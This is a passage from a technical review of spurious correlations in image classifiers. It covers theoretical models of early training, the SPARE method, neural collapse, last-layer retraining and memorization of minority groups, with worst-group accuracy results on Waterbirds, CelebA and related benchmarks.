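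The label *y* and the attribute *a* are each +1 or −1. The minority groups, where *a* ≠ *y*, make up a share *α* of each class. Each example has two features, both with standard deviation *α*. The first has mean 4*a*, and the second has mean *a* + 3*y*. The table gives the group centroids and their scores under two heads.

| Group | Share of its class | Centroid | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (−1, 4) |
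|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = +1, *a* = +1 | 1 − *α* | (4, 4) | +8 | +12 |
| *y* = +1, *a* = −1 | *α* | (−4, 2) | −2 | +12 |
| *y* = −1, *a* = +1 | *α* | (4, −2) | +2 | −12 |
| *y* = −1, *a* = −1 | 1 − *α* | (−4, −4) | −8 | −12 |

When the head's weight vector has a fixed maximum length, the direction (1, 1) gives the majority groups the largest possible scores. As *α* approaches zero, the minority contributes almost nothing to the average loss, and the ERM solution approaches this direction. Both minority groups then fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and their accuracy shrinks toward zero at least as fast as *α*. Group DRO instead yields the direction (−1, 4), which puts all four centroids equally far from the boundary, and its accuracy on every group approaches 100%.

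This mixture resembles the background-dominated layout. Each minority centroid is 8.2 units from the majority of its own class and 6 from the other class's majority with the same attribute, so cross-class proximity holds. The rule from the four-cluster sketch also holds here, even though the attribute shifts both coordinates. A head fitted to the majority groups fails on the minority groups because the gap between attributes (8.2) is wider than the gap between classes (6).

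The result depends on the limit on the weights, although Sohoni and colleagues describe the limit as a simplification that the result doesn't need. A head that puts the minority centroids on the wrong side has an average logistic loss of at least 0.69*α*, however long its weight vector is. The direction (−1, 4) classifies all the groups correctly. When the groups are compact, lengthening the weight vector in that direction brings the loss far below 0.69*α*, so ERM without the limit would classify the minority correctly.

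With a limit, the minority has to be very rare before ERM fails on it. Ignoring the small spread within groups, ERM puts the minority centroids on the wrong side when

*α*/(1 − *α*) < 0.8/(1 + exp(5.37*R*)),

where *R* is the maximum length of the weight vector. The threshold is a minority share of 4.9% for *R* = 0.5, and only 0.37% for *R* = 1. The mixture is thus a model of strongly regularized or briefly trained classifiers, which get the minority wrong even in training. It does not explain the ResNet-50 that fitted its training minority and failed on new pictures.

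### Early training of a two-layer network

The Gaussian example takes the features as given. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analysed a network that learns. (The first author is not the Yang of the CIFAR-10 study.) Each input in their model is a sum of three vectors,

*x* = *v_c* + *v_s* + *ξ*,

where *v_c* is the core feature of class *c*, *v_s* is a spurious feature such as a colour, and *ξ* is Gaussian noise. All the core and spurious vectors are at right angles to each other. The labels are +1 and −1. The network has one hidden layer, and gradient descent trains it on the squared difference between output and label, starting from random weights arranged so that every output is zero.

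The analysis builds on a 2020 result by Hu and colleagues, who proved that such a network stays close to a linear function of its input early in training. Theorem 4.1 uses this to work out the network's output on each feature alone after *t* steps. Apart from small error terms, it is

*f*(*v_c*) = *Ct* × *c*‖*v_c*‖² × *n_c*/*n*,

*f*(*v_s*) = *Ct* × *c*‖*v_s*‖² × (*n_c,s* − *n_c′,s*)/*n*.

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *n_c* is the number in class *c*, *n_c,s* is the number in class *c* with spurious feature *s*, and *c′* is the other class. The factor *C* equals 2*ηζ*²/*d*, where *η* is the learning rate, *ζ* is the average slope of the activation function at the start of training, and *d* is the number of input dimensions. The formulas hold for somewhat fewer than √(*d*/*η*) training steps, up to a constant.

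While all outputs are near zero, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the average of label times input to the weights of the linear function. A core feature always occurs with the same label, so its contributions add up, whereas a spurious feature occurs with both labels, so the contributions from the two classes partly cancel.

Take two balanced classes in which 95% of the examples follow the correlation. Each majority group is 47.5% of the data and each minority group 2.5%, so *n_c*/*n* is 0.5 and the difference in the second formula is 0.45 for a majority group. For a minority group it is −0.45. Let *r* be the squared length of the spurious feature divided by that of the core feature. Adding the two contributions, and counting outputs toward the correct label as positive, gives early outputs proportional to

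0.5 + 0.45*r* for the majority, and 0.5 − 0.45*r* for the minority.

| *r* | Majority output | Minority output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | −1.3 | 3.6 |

The minority falls on the wrong side of the boundary when *r*, the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature, exceeds 1/(2*ρ* − 1), where *ρ* is the share of examples that follow the correlation. At *ρ* = 95% this threshold is 1.11, so the minority is on the wrong side at *r* = 2. At *ρ* = 75% the threshold rises to 2, which means the spurious feature would have to be twice as strong as the core feature.

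The difference between the groups is 0.9*r*, which is positive even when the minority is on the correct side. Corollary 4.2 extends this to individual examples. If every majority group has at least *K* examples and every minority group at most *k*, then with high probability, for nearly all examples, the majority and minority outputs within a class move apart by at least 2*Ct*‖*v_s*‖²(*K* − *k*)/*n*, plus a noise term for each example. The groups separate clearly only if the gap exceeds the noise, so a weak attribute or a nearly balanced dataset may leave them mixed.

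Using real group sizes changes which minority group does worse. The following table applies Theorem 4.1 to the Waterbirds group counts, assuming that the two bird features are equal in strength and that the two background features are too. The calculation omits a constant that pushes every output toward "landbird", the more common class.

| Group | Early output toward the correct class | On the wrong side when |
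|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.77 + 0.72*r* | never |
| Landbirds on water | 0.77 − 0.18*r* | *r* > 4.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.23 − 0.72*r* | *r* > 0.32 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.23 + 0.18*r* | never |

A background a third as strong as the bird would be enough to make the network misclassify waterbirds on land, but the network would misclassify landbirds on water only if the background were more than four times as strong as the bird. The gap between the groups within each class is still 0.90*r*. In this model, the class imbalance affects which group the network misclassifies but not how far apart the groups are.

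The formula also holds for the logistic loss. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived the same initial rates using the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as linear in its weights, and assuming that separate sets of weights process the core and spurious features. When *r* exceeds 1/(2*ρ* − 1), the expected loss on the minority at first rises from its starting value of log 2, while the loss on the majority falls. They also separated the bird from the background in Waterbirds pictures of landbirds on land and fed each part to a ResNet-50 during training. The output for the background alone settled much sooner than for the bird alone.

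### When the core feature stays unlearned

In the first steps of training, the squared lengths of the features determine which has more influence. Theorem 4.3 covers a later point, after about (*d* log *d*)/*η* steps, when the nearly linear function has finished fitting the data. By then the decisive quantity is the noise-to-signal ratio, the standard deviation of the noise along a feature divided by the feature's length. Call it *R_s* for the spurious feature and *R_c* for the core feature. If the classes are balanced and the minority groups are a vanishing share of the data, the output on the core feature alone satisfies

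|*f*(*v_c*)| ≤ √2 × *R_s*/*R_c*, plus small error terms.

The core feature therefore has almost no influence on the output when the spurious feature is much less noisy, even though only the core feature always matches the label. On the majority groups, both features indicate the label equally well, but the squared loss penalizes the noise that each adds to the output, so relying on the less noisy feature gives a lower loss.

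A small calculation shows how rare the minority must be for this to hold. It uses *R_s* = 0.1 and *R_c* = 0.5, and the best linear function fitted to unlimited data from the model. With no minority examples, the function's output is 0.94 on the spurious feature and 0.04 on the core feature, well within the theorem's bound of 0.28. With a 5% minority, the outputs are 0.63 and 0.29. The minority centroid's total output toward its own class is then 0.29 − 0.63 = −0.34, so the function still misclassifies it, although the output now depends substantially on the core feature.

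A linear function cannot represent every core feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a label that depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it. A third input, the spurious feature, usually matches the label. They analysed a two-layer network trained on the logistic loss, without replacing that loss with a linear function. The weights on the spurious input grow exponentially at first and soon determine the predictions. Majority examples then have a small loss, which slows all further learning, and the strong spurious weights suppress growth in the core weights.

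LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log *d*, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. The scores of the two groups concentrate around values of equal size and opposite sign. The formula 0.5 ± 0.45*r* gives approximately the same pattern when *r* is very large. The result holds for training sets as large as the network would need to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent.

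The suppression can end if the minority is larger. In simulations with larger minority shares, several hidden units learned the core feature after about 500 steps, and both groups eventually reached perfect accuracy, although the spurious feature remained in separate hidden units. In an idealized calculation for a single hidden unit with an initial core weight of 0.01, the core feature takes about 1.6 times as long to overtake the spurious one with a 5% minority as with a 25% minority, and about five times as long with a 1% minority.

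Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had earlier observed the same persistence in networks trained on a wider range of artificial features. They also found that when both features are "staircases", whose simple parts help the network learn the harder parts, the network learns both features at the same time instead of learning the spurious one first. Methods that look for the minority early in training can then fail completely.

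### Clustering the early outputs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues tested their theory on a five-class version of Coloured MNIST, where each class consists of two digits and 99.5% of its training images have the colour assigned to that class. They used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, whereas the theorems cover fully connected networks. Until the second epoch (pass through the training data), colour almost entirely determined the network's output on the majority group they plotted, as Theorem 4.3 predicts. The outputs for majority and minority images were far enough apart for a clustering algorithm to separate them. Minority images with different colours also separated from each other. However, the correlation was extreme, leaving only about 250 minority images, or about a dozen for each wrong combination of class and colour.

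Their method, SPARE (separate early and resample), applies the corollary. It trains a network with ERM for an epoch or two, then clusters the outputs of each class with k-means, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score. In a second round of training, it samples examples from small clusters more often, weighting each example by 1/(cluster size)^*λ*, where *λ* is 1, 2 or 3.

Clustering outputs can find minority examples that errors would miss. Just Train Twice (JTT), an older method, also trains a network briefly, but then gives extra weight to the examples that the network got wrong. In the two-class model with 95% correlation, the minority is on the correct side whenever *r* is below 1.11, so it would produce few errors although its outputs differ from the majority's. When early predictions do follow the attribute, errors are a good signal. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust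 Classification* proves that if they follow it exactly, every error belongs to a minority group. This purity declines quickly. If the predictions depart from the attribute for a share *ε* of the examples in every group, the minority's share of the errors is

(1 − *ρ*)(1 − *ε*)/[(1 − *ρ*)(1 − *ε*) + *ρε*].

With *ρ* = 95%, this is 100% for *ε* = 0, 84% for *ε* = 1% and only 50% for *ε* = 5%.

SPARE did well on the standard benchmarks. The table compares its worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, with the best result from earlier methods that do not train on group labels.

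| Dataset | ERM | Best earlier method | SPARE | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.0% | 77.4% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 88.8% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

It was also fast, taking 1 hour 16 minutes on Waterbirds, against 1 hour 12 minutes for ERM and over 9 hours for JTT.

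SPARE's accuracy on Waterbirds depends on its resampling as well as its clusters. When Yang and colleagues ran group DRO on SPARE's clusters, worst-group accuracy was 87.6%, about two points below group DRO with the true groups. Resampling the same clusters raised it to 91.6%, while ordinary balancing of the true groups reached 86.3%. Setting *λ* = 1 would balance the clusters, so that training draws equally often from each cluster in a class. SPARE instead used *λ* = 3 on Waterbirds, which makes a cluster's total weight proportional to 1/size². If the clusters matched the real groups, training would draw waterbirds on land about 356 times as often as waterbirds on water.

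The choice of *λ* also looks less automatic than the paper suggests. The paper says the silhouette score determines *λ* without further tuning, with *λ* = 1 for scores above 0.9 and 2 or 3 for lower scores. But a Waterbirds class with a score of 0.886 received *λ* = 3, while an UrbanCars class with a score of 0.849 received *λ* = 2, so the choice between 2 and 3 must have depended on something else. On these benchmarks, the researchers also used validation group labels to choose the epoch for clustering.

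They used no such labels on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. They inspected the clusters by eye and found that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the minority frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. All the frog accuracies they report are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the test group had only 26 images and that SPARE classified three more of them correctly.

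The groups can also be told apart after early training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses a fully trained network to identify minority examples, with two forward passes per training example. Rebalancing the training data based on the identified examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for rebalancing with the true group labels. This is consistent with SPARE's theorems, which prove that groups separate early but do not prove that they merge later.

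### Where the assumptions break down

The right angles between core and spurious features matter less than one might expect. Let the label shift an input by ±*p* and the attribute shift it by ±*q*, with 95% correlation and balanced classes. After the first step, the weights are proportional to *p* + 0.9*q*, which gives early outputs proportional to

‖*p*‖² + 0.9‖*q*‖² + 1.9 *p·q* for the majority, and ‖*p*‖² − 0.9‖*q*‖² − 0.1 *p·q* for the minority.

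The overlap *p·q* hardly affects the minority output. In the Gaussian mixture, where *p* is (0, 3) and *q* is (4, 1), the overlap changes the minority output from −6.3 to −6.6 but raises the majority output from 24.3 to 30. If the two features pointed in partly opposite directions, the overlap would narrow the gap between the groups and could close it.

The assumption of near-linear early training is a more serious restriction. The theorems require more training examples than input dimensions. Coloured MNIST satisfies this, with 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each. Waterbirds does not, because a standard ResNet-50 input has 150,528 numbers, over 30 times the number of training images. The proof also requires any two inputs to be almost at right angles. Since two pictures from the same group share both their core and their spurious feature, these features can make up only a small part of each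 picture, on the order of 1% of its squared length for inputs of this size. A background that fills most of the picture is unlikely to meet this condition.

The theorems also assume random initial weights, whereas the ResNet-50s used for Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yang and colleagues note that clusters appear later without pretraining. On Restricted ImageNet, where they trained from scratch, they used clusters from the eighth epoch instead of the first or second.

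Corollary 4.2 shows that the groups separate in the network's output, which is a single number in the two-class model. It does not show that they form clusters in the feature space before the head. On CelebA, the researchers found that SPARE worked better when it clustered the features instead of the outputs, and suggested that revealing the groups in a more complex dataset requires more dimensions. Their theory does not cover this result.

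The inequality between accuracy and total variation holds for groups of any shape, but the mixture model assumes that groups are Gaussian. In the mixture, every group is one round cloud of the same width, so the positions of the centroids determine the best boundary. Le and colleagues found separate regions for young people and for people with beards among non-blond portraits, which therefore don't fit this description. A group made of several regions can have its centroid on the correct side of the boundary while one of its regions lies on the wrong side.

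## Experiments that follow features through training

The theorems behind SPARE show that groups can separate within the first epochs of training, but they do not establish whether the groups stay separate. Neural collapse suggests that they should not, since it predicts that a network trained for long enough keeps only label information in its training features. Several teams have tested this by recording features at many points during training. They found that the groups often stay separate, and that the features of training images are a poor guide to those of new images.

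### What collapse predicts

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020, in networks that they kept training after the networks classified every training example correctly. In the usual explanation, the unconstrained features model, collapse follows from the assumption that training can move each example's feature vector freely, subject only to a penalty on long vectors.

1. Keep the head fixed and consider one class. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the feature vector, so the loss at the class centroid is no higher than the average loss of the examples around it.
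2. The average squared length of the feature vectors equals the squared length of the centroid plus the variance within the class. Moving every example onto the centroid therefore lowers the penalty, so an arrangement with any spread inside a class can't be optimal.
3. With each class at a single point, the loss falls as the points move apart. If the classes are equally large, the best arrangement puts all *K* centroids at equal angles, as seen from their common mean. The cosine of the angle is −1/(*K* − 1), so two centroids lie in opposite directions and ten are about 96° apart.
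4. The head's weights for each class line up with that class's centroid, and the head then picks the class with the nearest centroid.

This argument does not depend on the images. Landbirds on land and landbirds on water have the same label, so they would end up at the same point, and no probe could recover the background from their features. However, this holds only at the optimum. A real extractor has to compute features from pixels, and it may stop far from the optimum or approach it very slowly.

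The argument also covers only training examples, because only they contribute to the loss. The loss does not directly constrain the features of held-out pictures. If the held-out pictures of a class collapsed completely, the head would classify either all of them correctly or none. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 has different accuracies on test groups of the same class, so its test features cannot have collapsed completely, although its training features could have.

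Researchers disagree about how far collapse extends to new data. Yang and colleagues report that Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) concluded that it happens only on the training set, while Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) found that it carries over to test examples and even to new classes. Part of the disagreement may be about how complete a collapse has to be to count as collapse.

### Clusters that survive inside a class

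In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, Yang and colleagues merged ten classes into five and could still recover the original ten by clustering, although NC1 had fallen as predicted. They also tracked the average squared distance between every pair of original classes. Airplanes moved close to each other early in training and only later moved close to dogs, which had the same merged label. When training ended with zero training error, airplanes were still closer to each other than to dogs. The pattern persisted when the researchers extended training to 1,000 epochs.

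The clusters were clearer when the merged classes looked more different. CIFAR-100, a related dataset, has 100 classes officially grouped into 20 broader classes of five. When Yang and colleagues trained on those 20 labels, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped in feature space, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses and trains stayed apart from the two-wheelers. Random groupings of the same 100 classes gave much clearer clusters. This suggests that groups that differ in their whole background, as in Waterbirds, would stay separate more easily than groups that differ in a small detail.

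Yang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer forms separate clusters for two subclasses that share a label. The theorem covers a period early in training, while the inputs to the hidden units are still small, so it doesn't show that the clusters survive collapse. It also requires the number of input dimensions to be much larger than the cube of the number of examples, which means well over a million dimensions for 100 examples.

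In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues did the reverse: they split each CIFAR-10 class into two at random and trained on the resulting 20 labels. The training features first formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and later 20, although the two halves of a class remained closer to each other than to other classes. Because the split was random, there is no way to predict from a new image which half it would belong to, so the separation between the halves must be specific to the training images.

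### Similarity between classes fades

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, found structure that mostly disappeared, unlike the lasting structure that Yang and colleagues found. They trained small transformers, the kind of network used for language models, to predict the last word of artificial sentences. In their simplest language, an input consists of a unique number, a colour word and a shape word, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The correct answer is one of eight labels, each combining one of two colours with one of four shapes. For this input, it is "red circle". The loss treats "red circle" and "red square" as no more alike than "red circle" and "blue star".

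Zhao and colleagues computed the inner products between the feature vectors of all 800 training examples and compared them with two ideal patterns. In the semantic pattern, the similarity of two examples is the number of attributes they share (2, 1 or 0). In the collapsed pattern, it is 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise. After 30 epochs, the features of some networks matched the semantic pattern almost perfectly. By epoch 10,000 they had moved toward the collapsed pattern, and the largest networks had moved the furthest.

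The correlation with the semantic pattern can't fall to zero in this test. In both ideal patterns, examples with the same label are the most similar, and the two patterns have a correlation of 0.71 with each other, which is the value that would remain even after complete collapse. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels. The semantic similarity again rose early and declined later, which confirms that it wasn't just a by-product of clustering by label.

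The decline was less complete in two more complicated languages. In one, where some word categories were much more common than others, some similarity between labels remained after 10,000 epochs. In the other, which had nested phrases and 16 labels, the narrowest networks, with 8 or 16 feature dimensions, kept much of the semantic pattern. A network with 8 dimensions cannot place 16 centroids at equal angles, because that takes 15 dimensions.

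Zhao and colleagues also analysed a simpler model that adds up one vector per input word and rescales the sum to length one. They proved that the first step of gradient descent moves the model's features toward the semantic pattern, and that the features have the collapsed pattern at the minimum of the loss. Without the rescaling, the features converge to a semantic arrangement. The outcome therefore depends on the architecture as well as the labels. Similarly, the subclusters in the CIFAR-10 experiment appeared in ResNets but not in VGG networks.

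The two papers' results don't conflict, because Yang and colleagues looked for clusters inside one merged label, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured similarity between different labels. In Zhao's languages, examples with the same label share all the attributes that the semantic pattern counts, so those attributes don't divide a label into subgroups. There may be smaller subgroups, such as dark red and light red, but faint clusters inside a label would hardly affect these correlations. In both papers, the class centroids moved toward equal angles, including those of the five merged CIFAR-10 classes.

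The random halves of CIFAR-10 are a closer comparison, because they have different labels but similar content. The similarity weakened late in training there too, but it was still visible after 350 epochs. Longer training doesn't obviously explain the more complete collapse in Zhao's simplest language, because those networks were updated once per epoch, 10,000 times in all, while 350 epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 137,000 updates at a typical batch size of 128.

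This suggests that long training moves similar groups from different classes apart more readily than it brings groups within a class together. Landbirds on water resemble waterbirds on water, as red circles resemble red squares, but the two have different labels, so separating them lowers the loss. Merging landbirds on water with landbirds on land lowers it very little once both are well inside the correct region. However, neither paper used data in which an irrelevant attribute predicted the label, so neither shows what happens when a shortcut is available.

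### Training with a shortcut

Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 and another on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each class usually comes with its own kind of image corruption that can serve as a shortcut. At most 2,500 training images (5%) broke this pairing.

Without the shortcut, the network collapsed as predicted over 500 epochs. With the shortcut, training had two stages. Until about epoch 60, accuracy on images that followed the pairing rose quickly, while NC1 and two other collapse measures fell steeply. Wang and colleagues infer that the network was arranging its features by corruption. The network then fitted the conflicting images, and the collapse measures stopped improving. The loss on the conflicting images eventually reached zero, but accuracy on conflicting test images remained low.

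How much the stalled collapse shows depends on whether the measures describe training or test images, and the plots' caption identifies only the accuracies as test results. If the measures describe training images, the head classified all the groups correctly, with zero loss on the conflicting images, even though the features of those images stayed separate from the rest of their class. If the measures describe test images, the stall adds little because the low accuracy already rules out collapse.

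Wang and colleagues blame the first stage. They think that once the network has arranged its features by corruption, a few conflicting images aren't enough to rearrange them. To test this, they gave the head an extra vector encoding each training image's corruption, so that the extractor didn't need to learn it, and replaced the vector with zeros at test time. With this method, the features collapsed further and the network generalized better, which supports their explanation. The method requires an attribute label for every training image.

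Lu, Chai and Wang tracked test features in *Neural Collapse-Inspired Debiased Representation Learning for Min-Max Fairness* (2024). They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, and ran the same analysis on two face datasets, CelebA and UTK. Test images moved closer to the centroid of their own group as training went on, but the two group centroids within each class did not align. The minority groups of the two classes also remained more similar to each other than the majority groups were.

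Lu and colleagues conclude that the head separates the classes much better than the features do, because the cosine between the head's two weight vectors approached −1 while the cosine between the class centroids stayed much higher. This comparison understates how well the features separate the classes. Every ResNet-50 feature is an average of non-negative numbers, so the cosine between two centroids can't be negative unless their common mean is subtracted first, which the paper's formulas don't do. For example, centroids at (3, 2) and (2, 3) have a cosine of 0.92, but they lie in exactly opposite directions from their mean.

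The difference between majority and minority groups is more informative. Suppose the label shifts the average features by ±*p* and the background shifts them by ±*q*. The majority centroids are then 2‖*p* + *q*‖ apart and the minority centroids 2‖*p* − *q*‖ apart. The squares of these distances differ by 16 *p·q*, so the minority groups are closer together exactly when *p·q* is positive, that is, when a water background shifts a picture's features partly in the same direction as being a waterbird does. Cosines rank the pairs in the same order as distances if the centroids have similar lengths. Lu and colleagues' result therefore suggests that, on test images, the background shifts features along the direction that separates the classes. In both layouts of the four-cluster sketch, *p·q* is zero, so the two pairs are equally far apart.

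Lu and colleagues found that a method that optimizes worst-group performance narrowed the difference between the two pairs on Waterbirds, largely by bringing the majority groups closer together. Both pairs ended up about as similar as the minority pair had been under ERM, so the minority's position didn't improve.

### Collapse as an explanation of minority errors

Hill and colleagues tested whether collapse causes minority errors. They wanted to explain why LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found in 2023 that last-layer retraining could improve worst-group accuracy even if the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. This was puzzling because one would expect a new head fitted to equally biased data to be equally biased.

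Hill and colleagues first hypothesized that ERM collapses each class onto a centroid dominated by the majority. The head would then learn to separate the two majorities and fail on new minority examples. Held-out features would stay spread out, because collapse affects only training data. A new head trained on those features by gradient descent would gradually approach the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine this classifier, so group sizes don't matter. In the background-dominated layout, it has weights (1, 0) and classifies every group correctly.

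The measurements contradict the first part of this hypothesis. The hypothesis requires NC1 to be close to zero on training data and much larger on held-out data. Hill and colleagues tracked NC1 on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims as the spurious attribute. MultiNLI is the set of sentence pairs with negation words described earlier. NC1 levelled off after the first few epochs on all four datasets, at similar values for training and held-out data.

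Unlike the networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments, these were pretrained, and Hill and colleagues adjusted them in very small steps. That may be one reason they collapsed less. The measure also probably used the features before the network averages them over the image, in which case it may have missed some collapse. But the hypothesis would have to explain minority errors in these networks, and they show no sign of collapse.

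The experiments did not support the second part of the hypothesis either. After ten times the standard number of steps, the new head was still clearly different from the maximum-margin classifier. Theory predicts slow convergence, with a worst-case error proportional to log log *t*/log *t* after *t* steps. Training for a million steps instead of a thousand reduces this error by only about a third.

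Hill and colleagues also checked whether groups with a larger margin on held-out data had higher test accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, −0.14 to 0.06 on CivilComments, and 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI. This is weaker evidence than the slow convergence, because the CelebA correlations aren't negligible and the margin is computed only from examples that the head classifies correctly, so a group could have half its examples on the wrong side of the boundary and still have a large margin.

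### Group balance in last-layer retraining

A simpler explanation for the gains is that the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 independently in the training and held-out sets, keeping the classes balanced and the total sizes fixed. For a fair comparison, they trained the ERM networks on both sets together. Retraining the head gave clear gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and reduced worst-group accuracy when it was less balanced.

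For each held-out ratio, they also computed the correlation between the worst-group accuracy of ERM and that of retrained networks:

| Dataset | Average correlation | Range over five held-out ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| CelebA | 0.74 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 0.995 to 0.999 |
| MultiNLI | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

CelebA fits least well, mainly because of one low value at a ratio of 0.2. With so few ratios, an unusual result can change a correlation a lot, so the direct comparison of accuracies is more convincing.

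The explanation also held when the held-out data kept the training data's group proportions. Retraining on this data without balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's on each of the four datasets.

Earlier successes had balanced the groups in less obvious ways. On Waterbirds, the 2023 study took its held-out data from the validation set, which has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. The background therefore can't help a head fitted to these images predict the class. On CelebA and CivilComments, the study compared retraining against ERM networks that a poor balancing method had weakened. The automatic feature reweighting method gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γ*p̂*), where *p̂* is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example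 with *p̂* = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with *p̂* = 0.9. Minority examples tend to have low *p̂*, so they get more weight without the method using group labels.

Balancing the classes can also change the balance of the groups. Removing non-blond portraits from CelebA until the two classes are equally large raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. Removing landbirds from Waterbirds in the same way cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that removing data in this way improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA but reduced it on Waterbirds.

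Retraining the head can also show whether an error comes from the features or the head. When Hill and colleagues balanced the CelebA classes by giving blond portraits more weight in the loss, ERM had very low worst-group accuracy. Refitting only the head, with balanced classes, raised this accuracy to within one standard deviation of the best ERM network's. The features must therefore still have separated the classes in the worst group, so the error came from the original head.

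### Why training and test features differ

LaBonte and colleagues saw this kind of failure develop during training. On CelebA and CivilComments, they balanced the classes by sampling the smaller class more often or by increasing its weight in the loss. Worst-group accuracy on test data dropped sharply as training continued. They suspect that the networks overfitted the minority group of the smaller class because training repeatedly used the same few examples.

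Minority features may also be more spread out. LaBonte and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalue of each group's feature covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the group varies most. They did this for class-balanced networks on four benchmarks, with three training runs per benchmark. Within every class, the minority group had the larger top eigenvalue, except in one run for the non-blond class of CelebA, where the two groups are almost the same size. However, a majority group in one class can have a larger top eigenvalue than a minority group in another.

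Greater spread can cause errors even if the centroid is in the right place. If a group's scores follow a bell curve centred 2 units on the correct side of the boundary, a standard deviation of 1 gives 98% accuracy, and a standard deviation of 2 gives 84%. But spread parallel to the boundary doesn't change the score, and the greatest variance could be in such a direction. In 9 of LaBonte and colleagues' 12 runs, the class with the largest eigenvalue ratio between minority and majority also had the largest accuracy gap. Guessing would give 5.5 matches on average, so this is at best suggestive of a link between spread and accuracy.

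Some of the difference in eigenvalues may come from group size alone. LaBonte and colleagues use all the training examples in each group, and small samples exaggerate the largest eigenvalue. If two groups had 640 independent features with equal variance, the measured top eigenvalue would be about 19 times the true variance for 56 examples, but only about 3 times for 1,057, the sizes of the two waterbird groups. Real features vary mostly along a few directions, which makes the error much smaller, but comparing equal numbers of examples from each group would remove the effect of group size.

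If minority groups are more spread out, their training and test features can easily differ. A few dozen examples cover a wide region thinly, so a network can place each of them correctly without learning where the rest of the group lies. LaBonte and colleagues did not compare the eigenvalues of training and test features, so their results don't establish that this happens.

You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, offer more direct evidence. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and measured its accuracy on each group:

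| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.34% | 96.98% | 0.36 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.83% | 35.68% | 12.15 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.64% | 56.98% | 12.66 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.63% | 96.26% | 1.37 |

They then zeroed out up to three of the network's channels (filters in its convolutional layers), choosing those with the largest weights or the largest loss gradients. This changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points on the minority groups, but by at most 2.15 on the majority groups. Replacing the weights with small random numbers had a similar effect. Minority accuracy on test images stayed fairly stable.

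You et al. conclude that a few channels memorize minority examples, while the network as a whole learns the majority. The difference between groups only weakly supports this. The 11.96-point change corresponds to 22 landbirds on water, and the 2.15-point change to about 23 waterbirds on water or 75 landbirds on land, so the minority change involved no more images than the majority change. Minority examples probably also lie closer to the decision boundary, where any disturbance changes more predictions.

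The difference between training and test images is stronger evidence. If the channels detected something useful about minority birds in general, removing them should have hurt test accuracy as well. Still, this network misclassified more than half of the training images of landbirds on water, so it had memorized much less than the networks that fit every training image.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes how complete memorization can work. In its model, each input has a core coordinate, a spurious coordinate and many coordinates of random noise that differ from example to example. The paper simulates a case where the spurious coordinate matches the label 90% of the time and is easier to learn. Without noise coordinates, the network first relied on the spurious coordinate, then switched to the core one to fit the minority, and ended up classifying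 new examples correctly. With noise coordinates, it fitted the minority through the noise without switching. The paper also proves that, with enough noise coordinates and a strong enough spurious feature, a linear classifier approaches 100% accuracy in training but predicts the spurious attribute instead of the label for new examples.

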